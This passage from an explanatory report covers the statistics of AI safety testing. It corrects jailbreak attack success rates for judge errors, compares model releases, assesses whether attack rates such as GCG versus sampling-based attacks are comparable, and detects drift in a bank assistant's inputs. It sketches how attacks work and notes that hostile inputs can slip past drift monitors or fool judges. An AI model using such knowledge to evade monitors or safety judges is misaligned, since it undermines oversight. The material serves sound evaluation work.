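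With samples this small, the correction is very uncertain. If the bank's specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the estimated success rate would be zero. At 99%, it would be 4.5%. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the variance takes this into account:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate in n trials, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ safe replies, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ successful attacks. With 300 trials and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the 95% interval is 2.3% plus or minus 4.7 percentage points, or from zero to 7%. More attacks alone could not reduce the margin below 3.8 points. When success rates are low, the bank should therefore label mostly safe replies, because its judge makes most of its mistakes on them.

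The correction can also give impossible results. An observed rate of 2% would give an estimate of −1.1%, which usually means that the true rate is low or the specificity is wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls the correction's denominator J, for Youden's index, and shows that errors grow as J approaches zero, the value for a judge that guesses at random. The bank's J is 0.87.

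Fiedler also shows that using the same correction for two models can make a judge's error larger. He compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction increased this to 33 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from human labels for each model's own answers and relies less on the judge when J is low. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. The test measured correct answers rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to attack success rates.

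Replies in adversarial tests are especially hard for automatic judges to classify because an attack can make them unusual. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for replies from four models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were often little better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already classed as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals, so the judges could be much more accurate on a full test.

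Even rare judging errors can greatly inflate the measured success rate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, independently each time, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in 100. A test that counts any flagged reply as a success would then report a 95% success rate for an attack that never works. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on many random variations had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. Feng and colleagues tested a similar attack that makes random changes, so judge errors may partly explain why its success rate rose above that of the other attack.

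Judges can miss successful attacks too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three language-model judges detected between 6% and 65% of harmful replies, depending on the judge. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful reply changed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. If a new release of the bank's assistant starts every reply with an apology, the measured attack success rate may fall even if the assistant reveals just as many balances.

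Gao recommends correcting for precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. In the bank's example, multiplying the observed 5% by the precision of 41% gives 2.1%. This removes the false successes but doesn't add the real ones the judge missed. Precision also depends on the true success rate. If that rate were 20%, the same judge would have a precision of 88%, so the bank can't assume its old precision holds for a new release.

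### Comparing two releases

Suppose 12 of 300 attacks work on the bank's current assistant and 24 of 300 work on the next release, so the rate rises from 4% to 8%. If the bank used different messages for each release, the two samples are separate, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. A common approximate test gives a p-value of 3.9%, while Fisher's exact test gives 5.7%. The evidence is borderline, and the choice of test shouldn't decide whether the bank ships the release.

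If both releases received the same 300 messages, the bank can compare the results in pairs. Messages that worked on both releases, or on neither, say nothing about which is more vulnerable. Only those with different results matter. If the releases are equally vulnerable, each of these is equally likely to have worked on either one, like a coin toss. This is the basis of McNemar's test, and the result depends on how many of the successes overlap:

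| Worked on both | Worked only on the current release | Worked only on the new release | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 6.5% |

The totals are 12 and 24 in every row. In the first row, the bank has strong evidence that the new release is worse on these messages, because 14 of the 16 results that changed got worse. The evidence in the last row is no stronger than a comparison of separate samples would give. The bank therefore needs the test harness to report the result for every message as well as the totals.

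The messages still have to be independent. If the 14 new successes are all versions of one idea, the bank has found one new weakness, and the p-value of 0.4% is far too small. That weakness could still be serious, and the testers should read the replies before they worry about the statistics.

Judge error also affects the comparison. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both releases, the false successes largely cancel out, and the true difference is the observed difference divided by J, or 4 / 0.87 ≈ 4.6 percentage points. But if the new release writes in a different style and the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 93% as a result, that alone would raise the observed rate by almost four points, nearly the whole increase. People should therefore label replies from both releases, preferably without knowing which release wrote them.

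### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that the test measure those quantities. In their medical analogy, researchers compare two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with an old one, which would be unfair however large the sample.

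To meet these conditions, they ask testers to define a threat model before calculating anything. The model specifies what counts as success, the attacker's likely goals and the resources the attacker can use. The bank might define success as revealing another customer's balance in any form, choose goals that involve customers' private data, and allow the attacker one account and ten messages. Its exact-balance rule then only approximates success, because it misses rounded amounts.

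Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, GCG, adds a specially constructed string of characters to a request, and had a 31% success rate. The other, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and had an 89% success rate. For each request, GCG got one reply, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and used the one that a scoring model rated highest. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

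Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 replies under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, mainly because more requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one. Much of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from counting a request as a success if any of its many replies succeeded.

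Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the original request. An earlier study had tested 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts for each request, and its highest success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the original requests 50 times without any attack, at a temperature of 2.0, they got 83%. Repetition is therefore a baseline that a new attack should beat. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the studies used different judges. Text generated at such a high temperature can also be incoherent, and with 50 replies per request the judge has many chances to make a mistake.

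Their first examples of poor validity are prompts from the same earlier study. Its 160 supposedly harmful prompts included one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts may only mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

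Using the same judge isn't enough to make two systems' attack success rates comparable, because the judge can make different kinds of mistakes on each. In a calculated example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but these differences produce average measured rates of 46% and 60%. In a published comparison of Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice of judge changed which model had the higher rate. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

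This argument applies only to comparisons. A single reply containing Ben's real balance proves that the assistant can reveal it, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly accept using red teaming to show that such a failure is possible.

### One fixed suite over time

The bank has good reason to keep sending the same messages to each release, because it can then compare the results message by message. It can also keep the old replies and rescore them if it changes the judge. The attack success rate can be useful for comparing releases even if it doesn't equal the risk from real attackers, as long as a weaker assistant would fail more of the tests.

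Anthropic used the same Gray Swan benchmark for successive releases. According to Schneier on Security, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is better evidence of progress than two rates from different tests, though it comes from the developer. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Because many attacks share a scenario, the result is less certain than it would be with 1,130 independent trials.

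Before comparing releases, the bank needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Srivastava and colleagues suggest using several runs to establish a benchmark. For example, the bank could run the suite against the same release on five nights. This would show how much results vary between runs, but not how they would change with different messages.

A fixed suite becomes less useful if developers train on it, because a new release may then do better on the test without being safer in general. Chouldechova and colleagues give this as a reason why repeating a benchmark doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. They add that different tests can sometimes be comparable. For example, testers of a system that serves English and French speakers need different prompts in each language but can use the same definition of harm.

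A suite can also become too easy. The Gray Swan benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score, according to TechFeed. Such a suite can't measure further improvement, but the bank should keep it because it can still show that a new release is worse than the last.

Unlike fixed messages, real attackers can adapt to the replies they get. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tasks differed too, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but treating 0.5% as the limit of an attacker's success rate would be risky.

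The bank will also want to add new attacks, which can distort the trend. If it adds 20 successful attacks to a suite where 12 of 300 work, the rate rises from 4% to 10% (32 of 320) even though the assistant hasn't changed. The rate can then fall at the next release even if the assistant is no better. If the testers added each new attack after a single success, but each works on only 30% of attempts, about six of the 20 will work on the next run. The bank should keep a separate rate for the original 300 messages, and run the new ones again on the current release before using them in a comparison.

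## How is a change in production inputs detected?

A drift monitor computes one or more numbers for each message in the reference sample and in a window of recent messages. It then measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are and passes the result to an alarm rule. After an alarm, operators typically investigate, repair the data pipeline or retrain the model, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026).

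### Choosing what to compare

The reference sample has to cover the normal cycles of the business. If the bank collects it only on weekdays, but customers ask more about cards at weekends, the monitor may raise an alarm every Saturday. The bank could avoid this by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays.

A fixed reference sample eventually goes out of date. After a lasting but harmless change, the monitor will keep raising alarms until someone replaces the sample. Comparing each week with the previous one avoids this but can miss slow drift. If the share of conversations about loans rises by half a percentage point a week, it goes from 20% to 46% in a year, but each weekly comparison shows a change of only half a point.

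Some monitors also need training data, for example to build a classifier that sorts messages by topic. Seldon recommends keeping this data separate from the reference sample. Otherwise the classifier may overfit to the reference messages, and the monitor will then flag drift too often in new ones.

### Topic shares

Suppose the bank's topics move from 50% accounts, 30% cards and 20% loans to 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) puts a single number on this change. Banks have long used it to check whether the customers they score for credit still resemble those on whom they built the scoring model. The formula is

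PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of category j in the reference sample and pⱼ is its current share. For the bank,

PSI = (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063.

No term can be negative, so a fall in one category can't cancel out a rise in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, so the bank would get no alarm even though the share of loan questions has risen by half. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative that averages the standardised change in each category. It gives 0.15 here, which is above the paper's suggested cut-off of 0.1, so it would flag the change.

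The PSI calculation does not include sample size, so the result is 0.063 whether the current shares come from 50 conversations or 10,000. The PSI also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one sample, as would happen if the bank added a cryptocurrency category and the reference sample had no questions about it.

As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, measures of this kind also can't distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how the bank measures them. If a new version of the topic classifier counts overdraft questions as loans, the PSI will rise even though customers are asking the same things. The bank should therefore run any new classifier on the reference messages as well.

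The chi-squared test does take sample size into account. It compares the observed count O in each category of each sample with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same mix:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

With 1,000 conversations in each sample, the reference counts are 500, 300 and 200, and the current counts are 400, 300 and 300. The expected counts are the averages, 450, 300 and 250. This gives

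X² = 2 × 50²/450 + 2 × 50²/250 ≈ 31.1.

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a value this large about once in six million comparisons. With only 50 conversations in each sample, the same shares give an X² of 1.6 and a p-value of 46%. The test is unreliable when some expected counts are very small, and a common rule is that each should be at least five. With very large samples, the test detects differences too small to matter.

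Window length is a compromise between speed and sensitivity. If the reference shares are exact and the false alarm rate is 5%, a window of 50 conversations, about seven minutes of the bank's traffic, detects the move to 40/30/30 only about 37% of the time, while a window of 200 detects it more than 90% of the time. A very long window, however, mixes conversations from before and after the change. One day after the change, loans would make up only 21.4% of a seven-day window.

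### Message length and other measurements

For a quantity such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids the need to choose categories. Let F(x) be the share of messages with at most x words. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples at any length:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_current(x)|.

Suppose 30% of messages had at most eight words before a bank launched its phone app, and 48% do now. The gap between the two cumulative distributions at eight words is 0.18, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest such gap, is at least 0.18. With 1,000 messages in each sample, a D above about 0.06 occurs by chance only 5% of the time, so the test detects the change.

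The test is most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, according to DataEval's *Drift*, part of the documentation for a data-monitoring library. If 2% of customers start pasting entire contracts into the chat, D may rise by only 0.02, and the bank will probably miss the change. The Anderson–Darling test would be a better choice here because it gives more weight to extreme values.

The KS test also requires values with a natural order, which topics don't have. Like the chi-squared test, it can be too sensitive with large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, although few practitioners would care about a change this small.

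### Several features at once

The bank can run a separate test on each feature, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 features and an overall limit of 5%, the bank flags a change in a feature only if that feature's test has a p-value below 0.16%. This threshold is often stricter than necessary when the features are related, so the bank may miss more changes.

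Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all messages are short, and half are about cards and the rest about loans. At first, all the short messages are about cards, but later they are all about loans. Half of all messages are still short and half are still about loans, so neither test detects the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two messages are. A common choice is

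k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

where x and x′ are the lists of numbers that represent the messages, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical messages have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the current sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

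If these averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To test whether chance could explain this, the software pools the messages, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. If only three of 1,000 random splits give at least 0.12, the p-value is about 0.3%.

If the kernel is "characteristic", as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) calls it, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The kernel above is characteristic, but a sample may still be too small to reveal a difference. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the test becomes less able to detect comparable differences as the number of features grows. The test is also slow because it compares messages in pairs. Two samples of 1,000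 messages contain about two million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The software trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. If it classifies 540 of 1,000 test messages correctly (54%), the p-value is about 0.6%. If it classifies 108 of 200 correctly, the accuracy is the same, but the p-value is about 14%.

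This method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what might have changed. Staff can also read the messages that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. The main drawback is that messages used for training can't also be used for the test, which makes the method unsuitable for small samples, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes. The classifier may also pick up on a trivial difference. If every new message contains the current date, it can tell new messages from old ones almost perfectly even though customers are asking the same questions as before.

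### Comparing the model's outputs

The bank's assistant already sorts messages by topic, so the bank can compare the predicted topics instead of the messages. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this black-box shift detection because it requires only the model's outputs. In the paper's example, a model that normally detects pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays suddenly detects it in 5%. The model is the same, so the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

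The true rate of pneumonia needn't be 5%, because the model makes mistakes. Under label shift, however, the bank can correct for such mistakes in the same way as for judge errors in an adversarial test. Suppose its topic classifier recognises 85% of loan messages and wrongly labels 5% of other messages as loans. The predicted loan share is then

0.85L + 0.05(1 − L) = 0.05 + 0.80L,

where L is the true share. When L rises from 20% to 30%, the predicted share rises from 21% to 29%. Working backwards, (0.29 − 0.05) / 0.80 gives the true share of 30%.

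The correction assumes that the messages typical of each topic stay the same, so the classifier's error rates do too. Every current topic must also appear in the reference sample, and the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true topics, must be invertible. This means roughly that the classifier must respond differently to each topic. If it labelled 30% of loan messages and 30% of all other messages as loans, it would label 30% of messages as loans whatever the true loan share was, so the true share could not be estimated from its predictions.

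Lipton and colleagues prove that, when these assumptions hold, the predicted shares stay the same only if the true shares do. Without the assumptions, a change in the predictions still means that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change while the predictions stay the same. For example, the phone app's switch to short fragments may leave the predicted topics unchanged.

A served-model change can also alter the predicted topics, so the bank would be better off using a small topic classifier that it controls.

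### What *Failing Loudly* found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). They altered the test images and measured how often each method detected the change at a 5% significance level.

The researchers simulated ten kinds of shift. Some added random noise or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool an image classifier. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

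The detection rates below are averages over all the simulated shifts:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Image classifier's predicted classes, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Original pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained neural network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
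| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Black-box shift detection did best overall, even though many of the shifts broke its assumptions. It did much better with the classifier's probabilities than with its predicted classes. If the confidence of the bank's topic classifier that a message is about a loan drops from 95% to 60%, the predicted topic stays the same but the probabilities show the change, so the bank should store them.

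Running many separate KS tests worked about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. They didn't run MMD on 10,000 images because it required too much computation.

The averages depend heavily on which shifts the researchers chose. Black-box detection with KS tests detected large amounts of noise in 87% of tests with 1,000 images, but small amounts in only 10%. It detected that images of one class were missing in only 40%, although Lipton and colleagues designed the method for this kind of change, called label shift. Many of these shifts were very small. Removing a tenth of the images in one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share only from 10% to about 9.1%. The bank's move from 20% to 30% loans would be far easier to detect.

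Tests can detect real differences that don't harm the model's performance. The tests also found a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which people had drawn slightly differently in the two sets. Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to the image classifier.

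They also warn that these methods are not meant as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different images can be compressed into the same few numbers, so someone could change the inputs without changing what the monitor measures. They consider this very unlikely to happen by accident. Black-box detection found the adversarial images in 83% of tests with 1,000 images, but those images were designed to fool the image classifier, not the monitor.

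An attacker may not need to evade the monitor, because a few hostile messages among the day's 10,000 conversations barely change most of these statistics.

### What has changed since 2018

Rabanser and colleagues left text and continuous streams of data for future work. Later researchers have addressed both and improved the tests. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses an approximation to make MMD practical for larger samples. Seldon offers kernels that learn from data which differences to look for, and cites a 2020 study in which this approach worked better than training a classifier to tell old data from new.

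*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies several of these methods to a language model that chooses between listed options. It runs a KS test on a moving window and uses a chi-squared test to compare the last 50 predicted choices with their usual frequencies. It also measures how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. Other recent work tries to detect only harmful shifts. For example, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this for a question-answering language model with few human labels.

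### Turning text into numbers

Length and language are easy to measure but reveal little about what a message means. A topic classifier captures more of the meaning, but only in the categories its developers chose. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so the bank can detect a new subject without having defined a category for it.

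| What the bank measures | A change it can detect | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Phone customers send shorter messages | Loan questions replace card questions of the same length |
| Language | More customers write in Polish | English-speaking customers ask about something new |
| Topic | Loans rise from 20% to 30% | Loan customers ask about repayment fees instead of interest rates |
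| Embedding | Customers ask about a subject that has no category | Customers mention different amounts or dates that change the correct answer |

Seldon advises against running drift tests on raw text because the text in that form doesn't represent meaning. In one of its examples, an embedding model turns each film review into 768 numbers, and a second network compresses these before the test. Seldon also notes that the embedding model's training affects which changes the test can detect. For example, a general-purpose model might place all loan questions so close together that the test barely detects a shift from questions about interest rates to questions about repayment fees.

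The bank should embed only the customer's message, without the system prompt or any retrieved documents, so that changes to those don't look like drift. *SHIFT-JEV* embeds only the description of the situation and leaves out the options for the same reason. The bank should also keep the same embedding model, or recalculate the reference embeddings whenever that model changes.

An alarm based on embeddings doesn't explain what has changed. Someone usually has to read a sample of messages, which privacy rules may forbid.

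### ProxyDrift and private conversations

Microsoft's ProxyDrift compares structured descriptions of queries, so staff don't have to read the queries. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift is mainly meant to check whether the queries that developers use for testing still resemble those from real users.

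After each session, a language model inside the protected production system describes the session in 17 fields, including the user's intent, the subject, the tone and the type of document requested. Ordinary software adds four more: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of any attached files. If the model returns an invalid description, the system reports the error and lets it try again, up to ten attempts in total. Only the finished description leaves the protected system. For the bank, the description might record a short, informal, frustrated question in English about a loan, without the customer's words.

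Every day, the software counts how often each value occurs. For each field, it then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between production and the test set:

d = √{[½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ oⱼ ln(oⱼ/mⱼ)] / ln 2},

where pⱼ is the share of value j in production, oⱼ is its share in the test set and mⱼ is the average of the two. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. Unlike the PSI, it stays finite when a category is empty.

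Because a distance is hard to interpret alone, Levit and colleagues compare it with chance. They shuffle the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and calculate the average distance. The alignment score is

a = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance).

They call a score below one third bad and a score of at least two thirds good. If the bank's test set has topic shares of 50/30/20 and production has moved to 40/30/30, d is 0.106 and the average shuffled distance is 0.163. The score is 0.35, just above the bad range, whereas the change is not substantial by the PSI rule of thumb. With only three topics of similar size, even the shuffled shares are close to production's, so a moderate distance gets a low score. In the extreme case, a test set with equal shares of every topic would score 0 even if production's shares were nearly equal too, because shuffling equal shares changes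 nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average across the fields. Experts give more weight to important fields such as intent, and the software reduces the weight of fields that largely repeat others. Character count and word count, for example, shouldn't count as two independent signs of a change.

Levit and colleagues compared test sets with a week of production traffic from April 2026. An older set of Excel requests, which people had written to cover the product's functions, scored only 0.284. A synthetic set that matched the production shares and preserved relationships between fields scored 0.917. The synthetic set scored high partly because the software built it from the same production statistics.

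A language model also rated the Excel assistant less accurate on the synthetic set, with an average of 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.29 on the old set. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set made the assistant look better than it was. This is plausible, but synthetic requests may also differ from real ones in ways the 21 fields don't record.

To check the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write three queries from each of 450 descriptions, then had the classifier describe those queries. After they revised the fields and instructions, the average difference between the original and new descriptions fell from 0.282 to 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier still tended to label less common emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as neutral, which can hide a real change in customers' tone.

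The descriptions also helped developers look for weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Users gave more negative ratings to questions that depended on spreadsheet formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting, although none of the four differences was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Developers then gave Copilot more information about these features and retested five poorly rated cases of each kind. The change fixed three formula cases, two filter cases, one chart case and two cell-formatting cases. These samples are too small to estimate the improvement reliably.

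ProxyDrift's published evaluation measures how closely test sets match production, but not how quickly the system detects a sudden change or how often it raises false alarms. A bank that wanted to use ProxyDrift as an alarm would have to measure both and keep the classifying model fixed.

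## How is the alarm threshold set?

A monitor reduces the difference between two samples to a number, and the operator has to decide how large that number may get before someone investigates. For the population stability index (PSI), practitioners often use conventional thresholds. They take no action below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in Lewis's 1994 text on credit scoring. Lewis didn't test a statistical hypothesis or link the values to a particular size of shift. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The cut-offs also vary, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for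 medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

There is still a case for a fixed cut-off. In large samples, significance tests flag even trivial changes, so du Pisanie and colleagues prefer measures of the size of a change.

The trouble is that small samples produce large PSI values by chance. If nothing has changed and each sample has n conversations in k categories, n × PSI / 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the bank's three topics, this gives:

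| Conversations in each sample | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Probability of a PSI of at least 0.063 | Probability of a PSI of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 21% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | Less than one in a million | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The bank's move to 40/30/30 gives a PSI of 0.063. A PSI of that size could easily arise by chance with 100 conversations in each sample, but with 10,000 in each it is overwhelming evidence of a change.

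Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several cases. With ten equal categories, 50 customers and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of datasets. When they introduced a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of datasets with 50 customers and 0.03% with 500. They count the last result as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems harsh, since a cut-off of 0.25 ought to let a true value of 0.1 pass. But whether a shift of a given size leads to a rebuild shouldn't depend on the size of the portfolio. Results also vary between samples near the cut-off. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the PSI for a shift that averaged above 0.25 still fell below the cut-off in 27.5% of simulated samples.

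### A size that matters and enough data to detect it

Potgieter and colleagues replace the customary cut-offs with a tolerance δ, the largest change in any category's share that the bank is willing to ignore. Their null hypothesis is that no share has moved by more than δ. The test statistic is

Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ,

where qⱼ is the reference share and pⱼ the current one. They calculate how large this could get by chance if the true shift were as bad as δ allows, and the answer depends on the number of conversations and categories. A bank can set one tolerance for a warning and a larger one for action.

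The calculation is simpler for loans alone. Suppose the bank will tolerate any share up to 25%, five points above the reference, but wants to detect a rise to 30%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm at 25% and a 10% chance of missing 30%. The alarm limit L then has to satisfy two equations:

L = 0.25 + 1.645 √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

L = 0.30 − 1.282 √(0.30 × 0.70 / n)

A normally distributed value lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and more than 1.282 above it 10% of the time. Meeting both error rates takes a sample of about 680 conversations and an alarm limit of 27.7%. A smaller bank with 100 conversations a day would need about a week to collect that many, or would have to accept more errors.

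Confidence bands offer another way to account for sample size. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) calculates a weekly PSI for the number of credit enquiries per loan applicant, with ten weeks as the reference. In April 2020, when lockdown left as few as 82 applications in a week, the PSI jumped, but its band was very wide. From May the PSI was lower but stayed elevated, and its band excluded zero. The paper treats only the elevation from May as real drift.

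Their example is a good reason not to act on a single week with little data. But a band entirely above zero is weak evidence of drift, because the PSI can't be negative and two samples from the same population almost always give a positive value. With their formula, even if nothing had changed, a 95% band would be entirely above zero about 15% of the time with three categories and 92% of the time with ten. It would be safer to check whether the lower end of the band exceeds the smallest PSI that matters.

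### Many tests, many false alarms

If the bank runs one test a day at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Over a year, the bank should expect about 18 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction can be applied to days as well as features. To keep the monthly probability of a false alarm at 5%, the bank would test at 0.17% a day, or at 0.005% if it also monitored 32 features. At 0.005%, the permitted band for loans in the daily sample of 1,000 widens from 175–225 to about 149–251. The bank would then miss a rise in the loan share from 20% to 25% on about half of all days, compared with 4% with the narrower band.

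The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The software sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 5% × i / m, and flags everything up to the last one below its limit. If the four smallest of 32 p-values are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.5%, their limits are 0.16%, 0.31%, 0.47% and 0.63%, so it flags all four features, while Bonferroni would flag only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of leads for staff to check, where an occasional false one does little harm.

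Daily tests aren't independent, though, because they all use the same reference sample. If 1,000 reference conversations happened to include 220 about loans when the true share was 20%, the bank would centre its band on 220, and a band of 195–245 would cause false alarms on about a third of normal days, month after month. The reference sample should therefore be much larger than the daily one.

Weekly cycles can cause false alarms even if the reference sample covers whole weeks. If loans make up 21% of conversations on weekdays and 17.5% at weekends, the average is 20%, but a single band of 175–225 would set off the alarm on almost half of weekend days and 12% of weekdays. Separate bands for weekdays and weekends solve this, but each needs its own reference sample. Yearly events are harder to handle, because two years of logs contain only two ends of the tax year. The bank may have to mark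 such days in advance and have someone review them.

Detecting a small change takes a much longer window than detecting a large one. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of a miss, detecting a rise in loans from 20% to 30% takes about 190 conversations, and a rise to 22% takes about 4,300. The bank could run an hourly window for large changes and a daily one for small changes, as long as it divides the permitted false alarms between them.

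### Replaying quiet periods

No simple formula gives the overall false alarm rate when windows overlap, features are related and the data follow weekly cycles. The bank can estimate it by replaying logs from a period when staff found nothing wrong. It could assemble 200 artificial months by drawing whole weeks at random from that period, run the complete monitor on each, and record the monitor's highest value in each month. A threshold that only ten of the 200 months exceed gives a false alarm rate of about 5% a month.

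du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simpler simulation, which draws random counts from the reference shares and recalculates the statistic each time. This treats every conversation as independent. In reality, a fault in the payment system may lead hundreds of customers to ask the same question within an hour. Drawing whole weeks preserves such bursts.

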